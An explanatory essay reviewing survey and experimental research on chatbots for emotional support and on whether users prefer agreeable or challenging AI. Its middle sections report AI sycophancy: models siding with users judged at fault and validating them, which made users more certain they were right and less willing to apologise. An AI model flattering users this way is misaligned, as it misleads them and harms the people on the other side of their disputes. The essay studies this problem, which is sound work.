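Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, yet 49% of them said that chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The share was higher among young adults because fewer of them were unsure (15%, against 40% of the oldest group). Among people who answered either "hurt" or "help", 68% of the under-30s chose "hurt", compared with 74% of the oldest group.

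The young people who are critical of chatbots may not be the ones who use them for emotional support. If 20% of young people use them this way, the other 80% could easily account for the 49%. The 23% of under-30s who said that chatbots help with loneliness could even be largely the same people as the 20%. Only separate figures for users and non-users could show how far the two groups overlap.

People also judge chatbots' effects on themselves more favorably than their effects on others. Among chatbot users in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 16% said chatbots helped their happiness, 9% said chatbots hurt it, and 74% saw no effect. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% of adults said chatbots had eased their own loneliness and 5% said chatbots had made it worse. People who saw an effect on themselves were therefore about twice as likely to call it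 good as bad, while those who took a side about the effect on lonely people in general were about twice as likely to call it bad.

Both judgements could be right, because they concern different people. Most chatbot users turn to AI for reasons other than loneliness. When respondents think about people who use it because they are lonely, they may have in mind the suicides that news reports have linked to chatbots. Either judgement could also be wrong. Users may not notice that a chatbot is replacing time with friends, and people with no experience of AI support may be judging it by its worst cases.

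Parents were even stricter. McClain and colleagues asked one parent of each teenager which of eight uses they would accept for their child. Emotional support or advice was the only use that a majority opposed; 58% rejected it and 18% accepted it. More parents accepted casual conversation (28%) and searching for information (79%). In households with incomes below $30,000, 30% of parents accepted emotional support, perhaps because other help is harder to afford.

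People can also use AI for company without approving of it or thinking it's the best option. Among the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who used AI companions, 17% gave constant availability as a reason, and 14% said companions didn't judge them. Someone who talks to a chatbot at two in the morning may still think a friend would be better, and may not want their own child to do the same.

These figures don't measure whether people want warm or blunt replies. Pew would count a student who tells a chatbot about a break-up as seeking emotional support or advice, whether the student wants sympathy or wants to hear plainly that they behaved badly. Disapproval is just as hard to interpret. Robb told Klein that companions are made to be "agreeable and validating", whereas dealing with real people involves disagreement and friction. A parent with that worry objects to sycophancy and might accept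 a warm assistant that challenged their child, while another parent might object to any machine in that role, however it replied.

Elon's poll, by Rainie and Husser, comes closest to measuring how users want AI to treat them. In it, 55% of companion users agreed that AI validates their feelings, though that may not be what they want. 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them. These users clearly cared about its manner, but the figure doesn't show whether they had asked it to be gentler or tougher.

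## Do people want an assistant that agrees with them or one that challenges them?

In Rainie and Husser's Elon poll, 35% of the companion users said AI had seemed to "agree with you too much". This was the most common choice from a list of seven behaviours, most of them unwelcome, and people could pick as many as they liked. Adults under 45 chose it more often (40%) than older adults (23%), and daily users more often (39%) than people who used chatbots a few times a year (23%).

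Saying that AI agrees "too much" is a complaint, but here it may be a mild one. The question was whether AI *ever* seemed to do this, so a single fawning reply was enough for a yes. People can also notice a fault without wanting to give anything up to fix it. Among daily users, 85% agreed that AI gives them good advice, so at least 24% of them must have thought both that it gave good advice and that it agreed with them too much.

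The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) came closer to asking people what they want in its Global Dialogue on mental health and AI, which surveyed more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, 77% wished AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrective information. The article doesn't quote the question or make clear whether the 77% is a share of all participants or only of those who had grown more certain of their beliefs by talking to AI.

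The wording matters because few people would turn down better information. The 77% also combines two wishes. People tired of invented facts want correction, and people who read about politics may want to hear the other side, but neither group has asked to be told that their own plans are bad.

Readers commenting on CIP's blog pointed to another figure, the 44.5% who felt more certain about their beliefs after interacting with AI. That could be a sign of sycophancy, but the percentage would also include anyone who became more certain, as they should, after checking a belief that turned out to be true.

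### What do people ask for in their own words?

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied answers from PRISM, an existing survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave. One researcher read every answer and recorded which values the respondent requested or rejected.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and nobody rejected it. Friendliness and care came next at 23%, and 22% asked for politeness. But people who asked for the truth meant different things by it. Most just wrote words such as "factual" or "accurate". Others wanted the consensus of experts, or all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted views that were unpopular or painful to hear. An assistant that cites expert consensus would satisfy some of these people but seem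 to others to be censoring. One PRISM participant asked a chatbot about COVID vaccine safety and dismissed its factually correct replies as propaganda.

In another 18% of answers, people asked AI not to influence users' opinions or be biased. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". They might welcome a factual correction but resent being told what to do about a family disagreement.

Respondents disagreed most clearly about whether AI should seem human. Of the 15% who raised the subject, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and 10% had mixed feelings. One person complained of "cold and robotic responses", while another wanted AI to "maintain a distance". A third doubted that AI has feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Some respondents also distinguished between an assistant's defaults and what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human,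 unless otherwise asked".

Men were about 13 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness. People with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for these differences without predictions to test, so other researchers would need to confirm them.

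These percentages count what came to mind in a few minutes. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness probably still want it, since people may leave out what they take for granted. It was also difficult to decide which value an answer expressed, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately. The answers are better evidence of how much people differ than of how many want each thing.

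Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with language models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how people who value accuracy could end up rewarding inaccurate replies. They can only reward accuracy they can check. A participant who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up.

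### How do people rate an AI that takes their side?

When users ask who was right in a quarrel, they have even less to check the answer against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied such quarrels in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), which describes three experiments with 2,405 US participants. The 2025 preprint described two experiments.

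In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute posted on a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either sided with them or said they were at fault. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

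People who talked to the agreeing chatbot about their own conflict rated its replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and rated themselves 0.6 points more likely to use it again. They were a full point more certain that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both of these effects were larger in the experiments with imagined disputes. When participants in those experiments wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

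This is strong evidence that agreement changes how people see a conflict, at least for a short time. It is weaker evidence that they dislike challenge, because the disagreeing chatbot was instructed to condemn the user whatever the facts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some users may well have been in the right, and a low rating from them would have been fair. Even so, the reported differences imply that people gave the chatbot's replies an average of about 5 out of 7.

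Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant can seem to agree by helping without comment. They also asked participants how likely they were to use the AI again, but did not track whether they returned.

The agreeing chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems did. When the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had found the poster at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Cheng said in a Stanford article (2026) that AI advice by default "does not tell people that they're wrong". The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues described above, newer assistants also often gave way under pressure.

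### Is it the agreement people like, or the warmth?

One of the imagined-dispute experiments, with 804 people, varied tone as well as agreement. Some replies sounded like a close friend, and others were neutral and machine-like. Agreement affected how highly people rated a reply, whether they would use the AI again, and how right they felt, but the friendly tone had no significant effect on any of these. It did reduce the advantage that agreeing replies had in moral trust, meaning trust in the AI's honesty and good intentions.

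These participants read one reply about someone else's dispute, so the result can't show how much warmth matters to someone who has talked to the same assistant for a year. PsyPost describes research in which people felt closer to a chatbot when they felt it understood and validated them. That closeness may depend on both how the chatbot speaks and what it says.

Tech and Social Cohesion describes experiments in which Hruschka and Appel varied how a chatbot disagreed with people. The 1,035 US participants discussed political positions they cared about, such as their views on gun regulation, and the chatbot always challenged them. One version was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third did the same but also paraphrased what the participant had said and asked questions.

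People who talked to the third version became less extreme in their views, less hostile to those who disagreed with them, and more willing to talk to a human opponent afterwards. These results concern the effects of a gentle challenge and don't show whether people enjoyed it or would choose it over a chatbot that took their side.

Some evidence from shopping experiments suggests that a minority of people actively look for challenge. *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments by Lee and Shen on products such as a fitness robot. Among 634 participants, willingness to buy was highest when the seller presented the robot as a servant, slightly lower when it was a partner and lowest when it was a competitor. Highly motivated people, however, sought out AI that challenged their abilities. A robot that pushes someone to run faster helps with a goal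 they already have, so it is more welcome than an assistant that questions the goal.

Lee and Shen also found that sarcastic jokes put buyers off when they saw the machine as a servant, but came across as banter when they saw it as a partner.

### Do high ratings show what people want?

The case for trusting ratings over survey answers is that it's easy to say you want more correction, and it sounds good. Rating a reply that has just told you that you behaved badly is a harder test of whether you want it. On this view, people who keep returning to an agreeable assistant have shown what they value, and they know their own lives better than a researcher does.

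Validation can also be what a person needs. Kale, writing for Hopelab, accepts that AI can be too validating but asks why its validation is often easier to accept than another person's. Kale argues that people have learned to treat helping as fixing, and hurry to offer solutions or explain feelings away. If someone wanted to be heard before getting advice, their high rating of a validating response might accurately reflect that it helped them.

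The opposing view is that ratings measure only how much users like a reply in the moment. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Meng argues that companies that optimise for user satisfaction may bias models toward agreement even when disagreement would serve the user better. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which it withdrew, showed how this can happen. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a choice between two replies doesn't show why someone preferred one, or how strongly.

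The best evidence that people weren't asking for flattery when they rated an agreeing AI highly is that they thought they were getting an honest second opinion. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the agreeing AI "objective" and "fair", and those who talked to it in the live chat mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the disagreeing one. The researchers explained the deception only after collecting the ratings, so it is unclear how many people would have lowered their scores if they had known.

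Studies that follow people for weeks suggest that people can enjoy a conversation without benefiting from it. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, in which talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation but leave them lonelier. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, describes the university's smaller trial of 296 new students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted with another student, talked to a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, or kept a one-line journal. Only those who texted with a person became less lonely.

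Both studies looked at chatbots used for companionship, and neither shows whether a more challenging chatbot would have done better. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton thesis, notes that few controlled studies have followed people long enough to compare what they like with what improves their wellbeing. The claim that agreeable assistants harm people over months is therefore still based largely on single sessions.

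### Is it paternalistic to challenge people who prefer agreement?

A company that ignores its users' ratings and makes its assistant more challenging can be accused of paternalism, because it overrules adults about their own lives in the belief that it knows what is good for them. Lin made a similar argument on behalf of people attached to GPT-4o.

The charge is weak when users mistake agreement for an independent opinion, because they wanted an outside view and a more candid assistant would give them one. It is also weak when agreement harms someone else. The people on the other side of those quarrels never rated the chatbot, and they were less likely to get an apology if it had taken the user's side. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market pressure will reduce sycophancy, so they suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for it before release.

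The charge is stronger when a decision affects only the user, who knows the risks and wants encouragement. The PRISM respondents who asked AI not to influence them made a reasonable request, and a company can't meet it by making an assistant automatically criticise users instead of agreeing with them. An assistant could still point out that a product has no customers and let the user decide whether to quit their job.

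How much an assistant should disagree also depends on its role. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues point out that people expect different amounts of agreement and correction from an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Many people use one AI system in several of these roles, so no single rate of agreement would suit even one user all the time.

### Can users choose for themselves?

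Adjustable settings might resolve the dispute, since people who want to be challenged could turn that on and everyone else could leave it off. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies consider tailoring assistants to people's different values. In their sample, 12% asked for some kind of customisation and only 1% opposed it. They also discuss an earlier proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which would let people adjust a model within rules set by the community. A user might then be able to choose a gentler or blunter manner, but not to switch off corrections of dangerous medical errors.

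One reader commenting on CIP's blog had written instructions telling AI to "constantly challenge my thinking", and found it "sycophantic and nauseating" without them. The reader wondered whether others would do the same if they knew how. Another reader found it easier to take criticism from an AI than from a friend.

But most people probably don't do this. Only 28% of the companion users in the Elon poll had told a chatbot how to treat them. The rest may have liked the default, not known they could change it, or never thought about it. ChatGPT's personality controls would not have made it challenge them more anyway, since the controls change only its manner.

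A setting also depends on people knowing when they need to be challenged, and someone who is certain of being right has little reason to switch it on. The setting could work better if people chose it before a quarrel began, because someone who asks while calm to always hear the other side has thought more about what they want than someone who rates a reply while still angry.

The company would still have to choose a default for users who never open the menu. A neutral default would not avoid that choice, because many users would take a neutral reply as agreement.
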